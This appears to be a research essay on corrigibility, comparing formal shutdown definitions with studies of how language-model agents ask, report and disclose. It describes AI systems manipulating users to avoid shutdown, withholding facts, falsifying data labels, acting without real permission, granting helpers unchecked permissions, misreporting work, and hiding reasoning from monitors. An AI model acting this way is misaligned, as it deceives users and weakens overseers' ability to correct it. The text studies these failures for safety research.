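The second answer is stronger for a corrigible AI, since corrigibility is meant to allow for the AI being mistaken. It permits filtering as long as the user can find out what the assistant has left out. For example, a list can include the line "four incompatible versions hidden" with a way to show them, and a summary can link to the manual. This wouldn't work for the false GPU node in the cluster, because if the assistant added a note that the node wasn't real, it would just be asking the user which kind she prefers.

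## Definitions that require an informed overseer

In an assistance game, the AI keeps its user informed only as far as this raises the reward its designers gave it. Designers who may have got that reward wrong can instead require the AI to keep the user informed. Carey and Everitt require the AI to keep the human informed enough to tell when to stop it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, ranks truthfulness and three other safety objectives above the AI's task.

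### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In Carey and Everitt's model, the AI makes a decision, the human asks it to carry on or shut down, and the AI decides whether to comply. It then shuts down or carries on, and the human gets utility U, where 0 is neutral. H = 0 means that the human asks for shutdown, and S = 0 means that the AI and all its subagents have shut down. Deciding to comply and shutting down are separate steps, since an AI may try to comply and fail because it has built subagents that won't stop, and a human may turn off an AI that has decided to carry on.

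Let O be everything the human can observe when she makes her request, and U₀ the utility she would get if the AI shut down. An AI is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The AI always shuts down if she asks.
- Vigilance: if E[U | O] < E[U₀ | O], then H = 0. She asks for shutdown whenever stopping is better for her, given what she can observe. This must hold with probability 1.
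- Caution: E[U₀] ≥ 0. Shutting the AI down does not, on average, leave her worse off than neutral.

Vigilance is a property of the human, but the AI has to ensure it. If the AI does something that keeps the human from asking when she should, it has failed to ensure vigilance. The expected utilities depend on what the AI will actually do, even if she believes it will do something else.

The caution condition rules out an AI that makes itself indispensable. Suppose an assistant converts a user's files to a format that only it can read. Shutting it down is now worth −20 to the user, and leaving it running is worth −5. She has no reason to ask for shutdown, so she counts as vigilant, and the assistant would obey if she did ask. It fails only the caution condition, which requires shutdown to be worth at least 0 to her.

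Together, the conditions guarantee that the AI does her no harm on average. Whenever stopping is better given what she can observe, she asks the AI to stop, and it does. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. Her expected utility is therefore at least E[U₀], which the caution condition keeps at 0 or above.

### The chatbot that hides the calendar

Carey and Everitt's chatbot earns reward for keeping people talking. Suppose half its users enjoy the conversation, which is worth 1 to them, and the other half are bored, so it is worth −1 to them. Ending the conversation is worth 0. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate anyone and stops on request, the bored users leave and the average value to users is 1/2.

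The chatbot fails the condition if it flatters bored users until they no longer ask to stop, even though it hasn't disobeyed anyone. A bored user can tell that she is bored, so stopping is better given what she can observe, and a vigilant person would ask to stop. The chatbot also fails if it tells her that it will finish in a minute and then goes on for an hour. She would put up with another minute, but the condition depends on the hour that the chatbot will actually take.

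Now suppose the chatbot can see a user's calendar during a chat and she can't. One chat in five runs into a meeting. Staying is worth 1 to her if she has no meeting and −5 if she misses one, and leaving is worth 0. If the chatbot never mentions meetings, staying has an expected value of

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2

All chats look the same to the user, so if she were vigilant she would end every one. If she stays, the chatbot has failed to ensure vigilance, even though it hasn't lied. It can meet this requirement by mentioning every meeting. She then leaves when she has a meeting and stays otherwise, for an average value of 0.8.

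### If her wishes change

Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher, suggested in 2020 that people want AI systems to be corrigible so that the systems don't obstruct them, even if their wishes change. Carey and Everitt make this precise using a list of possible changes, each giving the human a new utility function and matching new behaviour. For example, a user who liked a chatbot comes to dislike it and starts asking it to stop. An AI is non-obstructive if, after every change on the list, letting it run is at least as good for the human as shutting it down.

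They prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if a human who was vigilant before it is still vigilant afterwards. One half of the proof uses the argument above that a vigilant human with an obedient AI always does at least as well as she would if it were shut down. For the other half, they take any lapse by the AI and construct human wishes that would make the lapse disastrous. If the chatbot ignores requests to stop on Sundays, they imagine a user who suffers so much from this that she would be better off without the chatbot. Obedience therefore has to cover requests that she would never make at present. The theorem does not require caution, because a human also does better with an indispensable AI than with that AI shut down.

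Because the theorem covers only changes that preserve vigilance, an AI can pass the test while weakening a user's judgement before she needs it. A user who enjoys talking to the chatbot counts as vigilant whatever it does to her, because she has no reason to ask for shutdown. The chatbot could flatter her until she would never ask, and still meet the condition. If she later tired of it, she would say nothing and it would carry on. The theorem doesn't cover that change, because she would no longer be vigilant.

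Even so, the conditions protect her better than only requiring the AI to guess her wishes correctly. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask. It has the property Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment, because it works out what users want and stops whenever it should. But for a user who just wants the chatbot to obey her, it is worth −1, compared with 0 for shutting it down.

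Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-aligned AI must keep its overseer vigilant and follow the shutdown requests she actually makes if it is cautious, can reliably shut itself down, doesn't always do so, and is uncertain enough about her values that it can't rule out that she needs it to stop. The AI must keep her vigilant because of this uncertainty, much as uncertainty made the AI wait in the off-switch game.

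### How little the AI can tell her

Carey and Everitt propose using constrained optimisation to build an AI that meets the definition. The AI maximises the reward R for its task but may choose only policies that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution. If at least one policy satisfies them, the resulting AI is shutdown instructable by definition. Any informing that results is therefore required.

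For the chatbot, R is talking time, so this method picks the policy that keeps her talking longest without breaking a constraint. The table assumes she stays unless the chatbot mentions a meeting.

| Meetings the chatbot mentions | Chats that continue | Average value to her | Vigilance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 0.8 | Met |
| One in five | 96% | 0 | Met |
| None | 100% | −0.2 | Not met |

If the chatbot mentions only one meeting in five, she has a meeting one time in six when it mentions none. Staying is then worth exactly 0, so vigilance doesn't require her to leave. Constrained optimisation selects this policy, and on average she gains nothing from the conversation. If only one chat in ten ran into a meeting, the chatbot could hide every meeting, because staying would still be worth 0.4.

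The table shows that a cautious AI that ensures vigilance can still withhold some information to avoid shutdown, although Carey and Everitt write that it cannot. The AI has to tell the overseer enough that letting it continue isn't a bad bet, but it may withhold the rest. The condition also doesn't cover facts that have no bearing on shutdown. For example, the folder assistant may notice that the backup of her other files has failed. Stopping the assistant wouldn't repair the backup, so she can be vigilant without knowing about the failure.

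They admit that the definition has other loopholes. The definition allows an AI to influence the human's mood, preferences or instructions about other matters, as long as it does enough good that she should still want it running. In their example, the AI cures cancer and also manipulates her into giving it more computing power. It may even manipulate her into being vigilant, for instance by frightening her with invented dangers, if its other actions make up for the harm.

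A human who asks for shutdown every time also counts as vigilant, even if she knows nothing about the AI. Carey and Everitt note that she could make fewer requests if she knew more about what the AI was going to do, but their definition doesn't require the AI to tell her. In practice, the task reward discourages the AI from exploiting this loophole, because it gets little reward if she always stops it.

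### A definition that needs the answer

Vigilance and caution both depend on U, the human's actual utility function. Carey and Everitt concede that designers with access to U could build an AI that maximised it and had much less need of the human's instructions. They also accept that a method that takes U as an input isn't a satisfactory solution, because a corrigible AI is supposed to help people even when its own utility function is wrong.

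The calendar example shows how an error in U can defeat the constraint. Suppose the chatbot values a missed meeting at −2 instead of −5. It then calculates that staying is worth 0.8 − 0.4, or 0.4, even if it never mentions a meeting. It therefore says nothing, and she loses 0.2 per chat on average. Because of the error, she also doesn't get the information that would have prompted her to correct it.

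Carey and Everitt hope that designers can approximate the conditions without knowing U. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the human to help her stay vigilant, and penalties for large or irreversible effects could replace caution. But their theorem requires vigilance with probability 1, and they expect some existing methods to fall short. Obedience doesn't depend on U, but it requires the AI to understand what shutdown means. An AI that runs an electricity network can't safely just switch off, and switching off an AI that has handed its work to other agents may achieve nothing.

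A tester could also compare the requests a user made with those the user would make after reading the AI's full records. This wouldn't require a formula for U, and it would expose the hidden meetings. But it would work only if the records were complete and the user could understand them, which brings back the problem of informed oversight.

### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi starts from the partially observable off-switch game with messages. The assistant receives five scores, in order of rank:

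| Objective | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off |
| Switch access | 0, less any change in the chance that the off switch works |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement it makes is true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | 0, less the average change in the prospects of a set of other goals |
| Task | The payoff of what happens, between −B and B |

The assistant multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The weights have to be far enough apart to enforce the ranking. For payoffs of up to 20 and a smallest possible impact penalty of 0.5, the weights 200, 150, 110, 100 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. A lie lowers the truthfulness score from +1 to −1, which takes 220 points off the total. It can add at most 100 points for low impact and 40 for the task, so lying always lowers the total.

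### Silence scores as well as the truth

The truthfulness score covers only what the assistant says. If the assistant stays silent, it says nothing false, so it gets +1, the same as for a full and honest report. In one step of the proof, Nayebi allows an empty message to replace a lie. The assistant then chooses between silence and the true messages by their effect on the lower-ranked scores.

Suppose the assistant is waiting for permission to delete the archive, and the user doesn't know that the archive contains the only copy of some important files. She will allow the deletion 10 per cent of the time if the assistant tells her, 70 per cent if it says nothing and 95 per cent if it falsely claims that there is another copy. Deletion is worth −20 to her. The table shows the combined truthfulness and task scores for an assistant that shares her payoffs and for one with a fixed goal of deletion,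 which is worth 10 to it.

| Message | Fixed goal | User's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| "This is the only copy" | 111 | 108 |
| None | 117 | 96 |
| "There is another copy" | −100.5 | −129 |

Neither assistant lies, but only the one that shares her payoffs tells her about the files. Whether a truthful assistant informs her therefore depends on the task reward. The safety objectives are meant to protect her in case that reward is wrong.

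### Low impact as a duty to warn

Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can omit crucial information and relies on the low-impact objective to limit the damage. That objective penalises actions that change how well the AI could achieve a varied set of other goals, such as keeping the power supply on. In the version in the workshop proceedings, published in February 2026, Nayebi claims that the objective blocks true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes.

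In the example, suppose that deleting the archive scores −0.5 on low impact because nobody could restore it. At a weight of 100, a deletion loses the fixed-goal assistant 50 points and earns it only 10. That assistant now scores 106 if it warns her and 82 if it says nothing, so it warns her. This is the closest the framework comes to a duty to inform.

The penalty is the same whether or not she wants the archive gone. Suppose deleting it is worth 10 to her, but the same warning would still make her refuse. An assistant with her payoffs also scores 106 for giving the warning and 82 for staying silent. It therefore tells her whatever true facts will make her refuse, even when she would be right to agree.

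Improvements also count as impact. In the game, the human can only allow or stop an action, but a real user who heard that her backup had failed might repair it. If one of the other goals is to keep her files recoverable, the repair makes that goal easier to achieve, and the assistant loses points for reporting the failure. The workshop version also includes a goal that the AI's own objectives stay the same, so it penalises the AI for getting a human to change them. Outside the game, this would give the AI a reason not to mention a fault that might lead the user to edit those objectives. This problem is more serious for corrigibility than the backup case, because the 2015 definition covers altering an AI as well as switching it off.

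### What the theorems assume

For a single round, Nayebi proves that under every optimal policy the AI waits for the human, leaves the off switch working, tells no lies and has no impact by the chosen measure. Within those limits, it does the task as well as possible. This holds however the human behaves and whatever each side knows, so private information no longer leads the AI to bypass her. The deference score rewards waiting, so waiting is a required behaviour. The proof assumes that the AI can always find a true message that leads to no impact. The archive example breaks this assumption, because the human sometimes allows the deletion whatever the AI tells her.

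An AI with these objectives can still harm its overseer. Nayebi gives a case in which an action is worth −2 to the overseer, shutdown is worth −1 and she approves everything. The AI waits, tells the truth and then does what she approved. To prove that the human benefits on average, Nayebi adds vigilance and caution as assumptions. In slides for a January 2026 talk, Nayebi likewise calls the AI shutdown instructable provided that the overseer is vigilant. Carey and Everitt instead require the AI to ensure that she is vigilant, and this requirement could make it inform her.

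Another theorem limits the probability of failure if the AI has learned its scores imperfectly. With the weights above, if the learned total is never wrong by more than 0.1 and the AI's plans fall short of the best by at most 0.1, the probability that it acts without permission, lies or has a forbidden impact is at most 7 per cent. If the total can be wrong by 2, on a scale that runs to several hundred, the limit exceeds 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing. The abstract describes the error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem holds only if the error stays below a fixed maximum in every possible case, including rare ones.

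The guarantees for many rounds are weaker. Unless designers also cap the AI's rewards, as Nayebi explains in an appendix, the conditions on the weights require it to count each round less than a third as much as the one before, or less than a fifth with the impact penalty of 0.5 used above. The guarantee that the human benefits is almost empty because it applies only if the worst expected task payoff is at least B, the highest payoff possible, and even then it allows no error.

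In July 2025, Nayebi called the framework the "first implementable framework for corrigibility" and suggested, for example, scoring a language model's truthfulness by checking its claims against retrieved documents. In the November 2025 revision, Nayebi instead claimed the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game", and in the workshop version added that the results are not a "turn-key solution" for current language models. The truthfulness score is the same in the first version and the workshop version, so silence still counts as truthful.

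### Asking first and announcing plans

Carey and Everitt's definition never requires the AI to ask a question, because the human's only instructions are to stop and to carry on. It does often require the AI to disclose its plans. Suppose the assistant is going to delete an archive the user wants to keep. She knows what she wants, and vigilance depends on what the assistant will actually do, so vigilance requires her to tell it to stop. She can't do that unless she knows about the deletion. The assistant can inform her with a notice or a question, but "Shall I tidy up the archive?" fails if she says yes without realising the archive will be deleted.

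This requirement is stricter than the one for facts. The chatbot could hide some meetings because she couldn't tell one chat from another, so only the average across chats counted. But she knows whether she wants the archive, so the assistant can't justify deleting it on the grounds that most users would agree.

The AI's reasons matter only if they affect the overseer's request. A mechanic who falsely tells a customer that patching her exhaust would be unsafe fails the test if she would otherwise have stopped him from replacing it and been right to do so. If replacing the exhaust is better for her anyway, he passes despite lying about his reason.

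Nayebi's deference score makes the assistant ask "May I?" before every action, however sure it is of the answer. It still asks about the archive when p is 0.999. Over a long task, the user gets so many requests that she may start approving them without reading. The assistant also can't ask "Which one?", as the decorator with two whites needs to, because its messages can only be true-or-false statements.

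The assistant tells her its next action in each request. Beyond that, the truthfulness score covers its statements about the state of the world and what it has observed, but not its intentions or reasons unless designers include them in the description of the world. The assistant could therefore get her approval for a series of steps, each with little impact by itself, without ever telling her where they lead.

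## Language models trained to ask, report and disclose

Developers of today's language models usually describe the behaviour they want in ordinary words and teach it with examples and ratings, rather than starting from a formal definition of corrigibility. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind might do this in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They follow Christiano in counting an AI as corrigible if it helps to keep its developers or users informed and in control. They suggest that an agent could clarify what the user wants before it starts, explain how it plans to do the task, and ask for approval before a consequential step such as an expensive purchase. Developers could also train it to tell people, unasked, anything it expects they would want to know.

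Shah and colleagues think that this may need only the right training data and rewards, not a new algorithm. They hope, as Christiano did, that a truly corrigible agent differs sharply from one that merely looks corrigible, so that the training would carry over to new situations. They also argue that the behaviours matter for safety because a user who sees an agent's questions and plans can monitor it, and may even catch an agent that is hiding something if it does so badly.

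Such an agent may, however, check in more often than people would like. Current agents are unreliable enough that users need many of these check-ins anyway to get the work done properly. Shah and colleagues expect that, safety aside, users would rather let more reliable agents work without checking in. Safety would then be the main reason to build agents that ask.

### Noticing what is missing

An agent can't ask about a gap it hasn't noticed. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took programming and database tasks that leading models could mostly solve, and removed or muddled three to five essential details in each. In one database task, for example, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being told what counts as quick. The 300 tasks contain 1,131 of these gaps, which the researchers call blockers. An agent can question a colleague simulated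 by another language model. The colleague supplies the missing detail if the question targets a blocker, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first when it was given all the details and then when it could only ask for them.

| Model and task type | Solved with full details | Solved when it had to ask | Blockers resolved | Questions that hit a blocker |
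|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The scores fall so far partly because a model has to resolve every blocker to pass. If it finds each of four blockers with a probability of 60 per cent, independently, it has only a 13 per cent chance of finding all four in one attempt, and about a 34 per cent chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 mostly went ahead without noticing the blockers. Gemini found more of them in the database tasks, but nearly two thirds of its questions there were irrelevant.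 On programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the blockers, and nearly three quarters of its questions didn't address any blocker. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

Trinh and colleagues score asking by the harmonic mean of the last two columns, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. An agent that asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and resolves four of five blockers scores 14.5 per cent.

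Trinh and colleagues also used this score as a reward to train a model with 32 billion parameters. Its questions improved, it solved more tasks, and training on one type of task helped with the other. This model earned reward for the questions themselves, whereas AssistanceZero earned reward only for the house it helped to build, so this model's asking was trained directly rather than derived from a reward for the task. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty that it couldn't resolve alone. The transfer between task types supports this conclusion, but both types use the same colleague and the same kind of planted gap, so a model that had only learned that tasks in this format hide several details would improve in much the same way.

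Every blocker in these tasks is essential and practically impossible to guess, so asking about it is always right. The folder assistant had a harder choice because it had to weigh an interruption against a risk, and at p = 0.97 it did better by not asking. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) proposes a test closer to that choice. An agent receives incomplete records, questions a person who holds the missing facts, and submits a plan. A solver then calculates how much each missing fact could change the best decision, which is the value of information from the folder example, so no human judge has to decide whether a question was worth asking.

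### Asking late, or about the wrong thing

In an earlier experiment, *Ambig-SWE* (2025), researchers removed details from well-known programming tasks. Models struggled to tell a vague instruction from a complete one, and so to recognise when they needed answers from the user. When they did interact with the user about vague instructions, their performance improved by up to 74 per cent.

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for removing information about a long task's goals, constraints, inputs or context. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave four leading models 84 tasks with information missing, then supplied it at set points whether or not the model had asked. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value after the first tenth of the task, while information about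 inputs stayed useful until about halfway. When the models had to decide for themselves when to ask, none asked at the best time for any kind of information. One asked in 52 per cent of sessions, which the researchers consider too often, and another never asked.

Asking everything at the start would not solve this. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the database tasks but not inspect the databases, it resolved 11 per cent of the blockers instead of 61 per cent. It could see most gaps only after starting work. An agent therefore has to investigate before it can ask good questions, and stop before it builds much on a wrong guess. This is easier in the folder, where the assistant can inspect everything before it deletes anything.

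*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a web browser. A language model played 44 users, who put 74 fixed tasks into their own words and often left out requirements. The agents could ask up to five questions per task. On average, they met 69 per cent of the requirements when they had the original instructions but 44 per cent when they worked from the users' requests. Only 24 per cent of their 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out.

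Better questions would have recovered only part of the loss, because in about 60 per cent of the cases that lost points, the agent acted on what the user had raised and still got something wrong. Requiring GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, to ask a clarifying question was also not enough to recover the loss.

Li and colleagues also found that a test can count good behaviour as failure. One simulated user, a retiree hiring a freelancer, wanted to confirm a fixed price before anything was sent. The agent stopped before sending the offer and the user gave it full marks, but the automatic checker failed it because no offer had been sent. Such stops account for 11 per cent of the cases that lost points. Training on the checker's score would teach agents not to wait for users.

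*Asking What Matters* (2026) adds the condition that the user can answer. It examined 700 incomplete programming tasks to see which kinds of information were most closely linked to success, and studied what makes a question answerable. It then combined the two in a reward for training a model to ask. In the folder example, asking the user which software created the archive might settle the matter, but if she doesn't know, the question only interrupts her.

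### How often deployed agents stop to ask

The tests above use deliberate gaps and simulated people, while Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines real use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic trains the model to ask when a task is ambiguous.

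The most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent of cases). Other reasons included gathering test results or other diagnostic information (21 per cent), clarifying a vague request (13 per cent), getting missing passwords or access (12 per cent) and getting approval (11 per cent). Claude itself sorted the cases into these categories. An agent that asks for a password already knows what the user wants and only lacks the means to do it, so its request is not clarification in the sense used here.

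The pattern suggests that the agent has some sense of when it is unsure. But Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent drafts a plan before making changes, may affect the figures. The logs also include only the questions Claude asked, not the ones it should have asked, so they can't show how often it guessed. They also can't show whether it asked because it was uncertain or because it had learned that long, complicated requests usually call for a question.

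By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval for each action, much as Nayebi's deference score requires. In Anthropic's data, new users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 previous sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That can be a good way to oversee an agent, but it depends on the agent showing what it is about to do.

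*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people hand long projects to humans and to AI, found that users wanted a lot of control without constantly managing the AI. It proposes that the AI and the user agree beforehand on which milestones and doubtful cases call for a check-in, and that the AI do some of the work of making each decision easy.

In the folder example, suppose the assistant has 40 files to delete and is 99 per cent sure about each. Asking about one file prevents an expected harm of 0.2 units, but the interruption subtracts 1, so asking about every file separately loses 32 units. A single message listing all 40 prevents the same total expected harm of 8 units with one interruption, a net gain of 7, as long as she reads the list.

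### Permission before acting

Developers can also tell a model when it must ask. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a confirmation policy, instructions that list when the agent must pause for the user's approval, such as before some messages and purchases. OpenAI trained Astra to follow this policy. The company then tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted how often each did something unintended.

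| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The written policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. Astra was already careful without it, which suggests that its training had taught much of what the policy requires. The results show fewer bad outcomes but don't distinguish an agent that asked from one that found the safe route alone, so they are only indirect evidence about asking.

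An agent may also learn to ask for permission without learning to wait for the answer. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on difficult simulated security exercises in which some useful actions were outside the scope of the task. According to OpenAI, the institute reported that Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81 per cent) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 per cent). In some of these cases, Astra recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated. However, it often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

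OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' programming sessions, using each model in turn. Its monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, an employee asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the results. Astra did not ask before giving the helper every available permission and turning off approval for its individual actions. Cases like this were very rare, but this one is relevant to the 2015 requirement that any agent a corrigible AI creates must also be open to correction, because the helper no longer had to ask before acting.

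### Confessions

In the earlier example of a backup that the assistant had broken, the user marked the assistant down for damage she knew about, so it did best by saying nothing. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this problem. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a confession, in which it lists the instructions the answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

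In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences, although the counts were wrong, presumably because a careless grader would accept the labels. In its confession, the model wrote that the answer had not met the requirement.

Unlike leniency in the backup example, separate rewards give the model no incentive to cause damage just to report it, because the reward for confessing doesn't reinforce anything in the main answer. But OpenAI accepts that confessions reveal bad behaviour and do not prevent it. If the developers used confessions to lower the reward for the answers they describe, the model would again have a reason not to confess.

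OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of all cases. The share of violations it left unconfessed depends on how often it broke an instruction. That share would be about 9 per cent if the model did so in half the cases, and 22 per cent if it did so in a fifth.

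In another experiment, OpenAI trained the model with a deliberately weak grader, which scored both its answers and its confessions. The grader gave the answers higher scores even as they got worse, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will convince the grader.

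That explanation holds only where the grader can tell a supported account from a merely plausible one, which is the difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge. OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed confessions came from real confusion, because the instructions were unclear or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about deceit, but the model still can't tell the overseer what went wrong if it doesn't know. The model that wrote faulty programs in the study by Wen and co-authors may not have known they were faulty.

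A confession also falls short of informing in the full sense. The model gives one when a system message requests it, though a developer could request one after every answer and pass it on to the user. The confession covers how well the model complied with its instructions, but not what it learned along the way. An assistant trained this way would admit to deleting the archive against orders. But if it noticed that the backup had failed for some unrelated reason, it could omit this and still be completely honest about its compliance.

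The model was rewarded for admitting violations, and it admits them. These admissions don't show whether it aims to inform its overseer truthfully or has only learned what a confession should contain, since we would expect them equally in either case.

### Admitting failure without a prompt

Users mostly read a model's ordinary final message, which it writes without being asked for a confession. OpenAI tests whether this message misleads the user on programming tasks, for example by claiming to have run checks or finished work when the model hadn't. On tasks chosen to provoke this, Sol misled the user four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, the model gets a task that needs a web search, but the search tool is broken. Sol failed to mention the broken tool ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions its products use to discourage such behaviour.

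Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, also examined Astra for the system card. In one of its simulations, the model labels data for a research project on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 cases expected at the earlier rate. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the false labels were probably not random slips but depended on what the model read about the consequences. This is one of the few results that bear on motive, although the longer prompt may also have made the model suspect a test.

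When researchers asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. A duty to inform would matter most at that point, because the false labels are already in the data and only the model can identify them.

Apollo, which had only three days with the model, did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because Astra's reasoning so often mentioned that it might be in a test. At the highest reasoning setting, this happened in 50.6 per cent of samples. A model that reports honestly only because it thinks someone is checking would get the same test results as one that always reports honestly.

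### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Before answering, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought, in which it works through the problem. This isn't quite transparency as defined earlier, because the model doesn't address the text to the user and the developer may not show it to her. But the model writes it before acting, and it is the most readable record of why the model acts as it does. Shah and colleagues recommend designs that keep such reasoning visible. They caution that it may misrepresent the process that produced the answer, but expect it to stay fairly readable because models learn from so much human reasoning.

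One way to check a stated reason is to change something in the task and see whether the answer changes. If it does, but the explanation never mentions what was changed, the explanation leaves out part of the reason. OpenAI tests language models this way. For example, it adds a hint to the task and asks a second model, the monitor, to work out from the first model's chain of thought whether the hint influenced the answer. Other tests in the set ask the monitor which steps the first model took to solve a problem, or whether it meant to cheat. The score depends on how many real cases the monitor catches and how many innocent ones it clears.

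On average, monitors that read Astra's chain of thought scored lower than those that read Sol's, at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the difference came from Astra's shorter reasoning, which was sometimes almost empty and often left out the evidence that the monitor needed. Most of the gap disappeared when Astra reasoned at length.

Two sets of tests showed a gap even at equal length. In Patient Opinion, a set of health questions, the added material shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them. In programming tasks that the model could complete only by breaking a rule, Sol tended to write that it was getting round the restriction, while Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary tidying of the code. OpenAI says that this need not be deliberate concealment. The tests show that something influenced the answer and that the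 reasoning doesn't mention it, but they can't distinguish a model that is unaware of the influence from one that leaves it out on purpose.

On the Patient Opinion questions, however, Astra's final answers acknowledged the added material more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the answers did better with Astra. Someone who wants an AI to be open with its user may care more about this than about the chain of thought, but a developer who searches the chain of thought for a motive the model wouldn't tell the user is worse off with Astra.

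OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it, according to the report. Most of the evidence that Astra could evade a monitor comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to try, and the company says it takes the trend seriously.

The cause is uncertain. Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning down, so it may have less need to write it down. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra than about the possibility that other companies would take the technique further and build models whose reasoning nobody could read. OpenAI is fairly confident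 that the design does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and that the company did not directly reward the model for how its reasoning looked.

The two claims in the overview are not independent, because OpenAI relied partly on the chain of thought to judge misbehaviour in the replayed programming sessions. If Astra writes down less incriminating reasoning, some of the fall in violations may only be a fall in visible ones. This matters more for minor violations, such as hidden uncertainty, where the rate of flagged tasks fell from 19.5 to 13.6 per cent, than for serious violations that show in the actions themselves, such as deleting someone's data. OpenAI also repeated its comparison of serious violations without the cases in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer. But this check also misses any suspicions the models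 didn't write down.

Confessions could make up for some of this. OpenAI lists confessions and monitoring a model's internal activity as possible additions to reading the chain of thought. In its 2025 experiments, confessions stayed effective even when the model had written no reasoning before its answer, but the tests were small and used a much weaker model than Astra.

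## Whether one principle could produce all three behaviours

Developers of language models mostly teach and test asking, reporting and disclosing separately, and a model can get better at one while getting worse at another. For example, GPT-6 Astra misled users less often than its predecessor, but its written reasoning revealed less about why it acted. If the three behaviours had a common source, developers could target it and get all three. Yudkowsky and Christiano both suspect that such a source exists, but they disagree about whether anyone has to write it down precisely before relying on it.

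### An AI that takes itself to be unfinished

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, which Christiano assumes Yudkowsky wrote, describes an agent that thinks about itself as its programmers do. Like them, it believes that it is incomplete, that they may have made mistakes in building it, and that it shouldn't do anything drastic or strange without asking first. If its calculations gave some action an enormous utility, it would suspect an error and show the calculations to the programmers. It would also distrust its own prediction of how they would correct it, so it would let them make the correction themselves.

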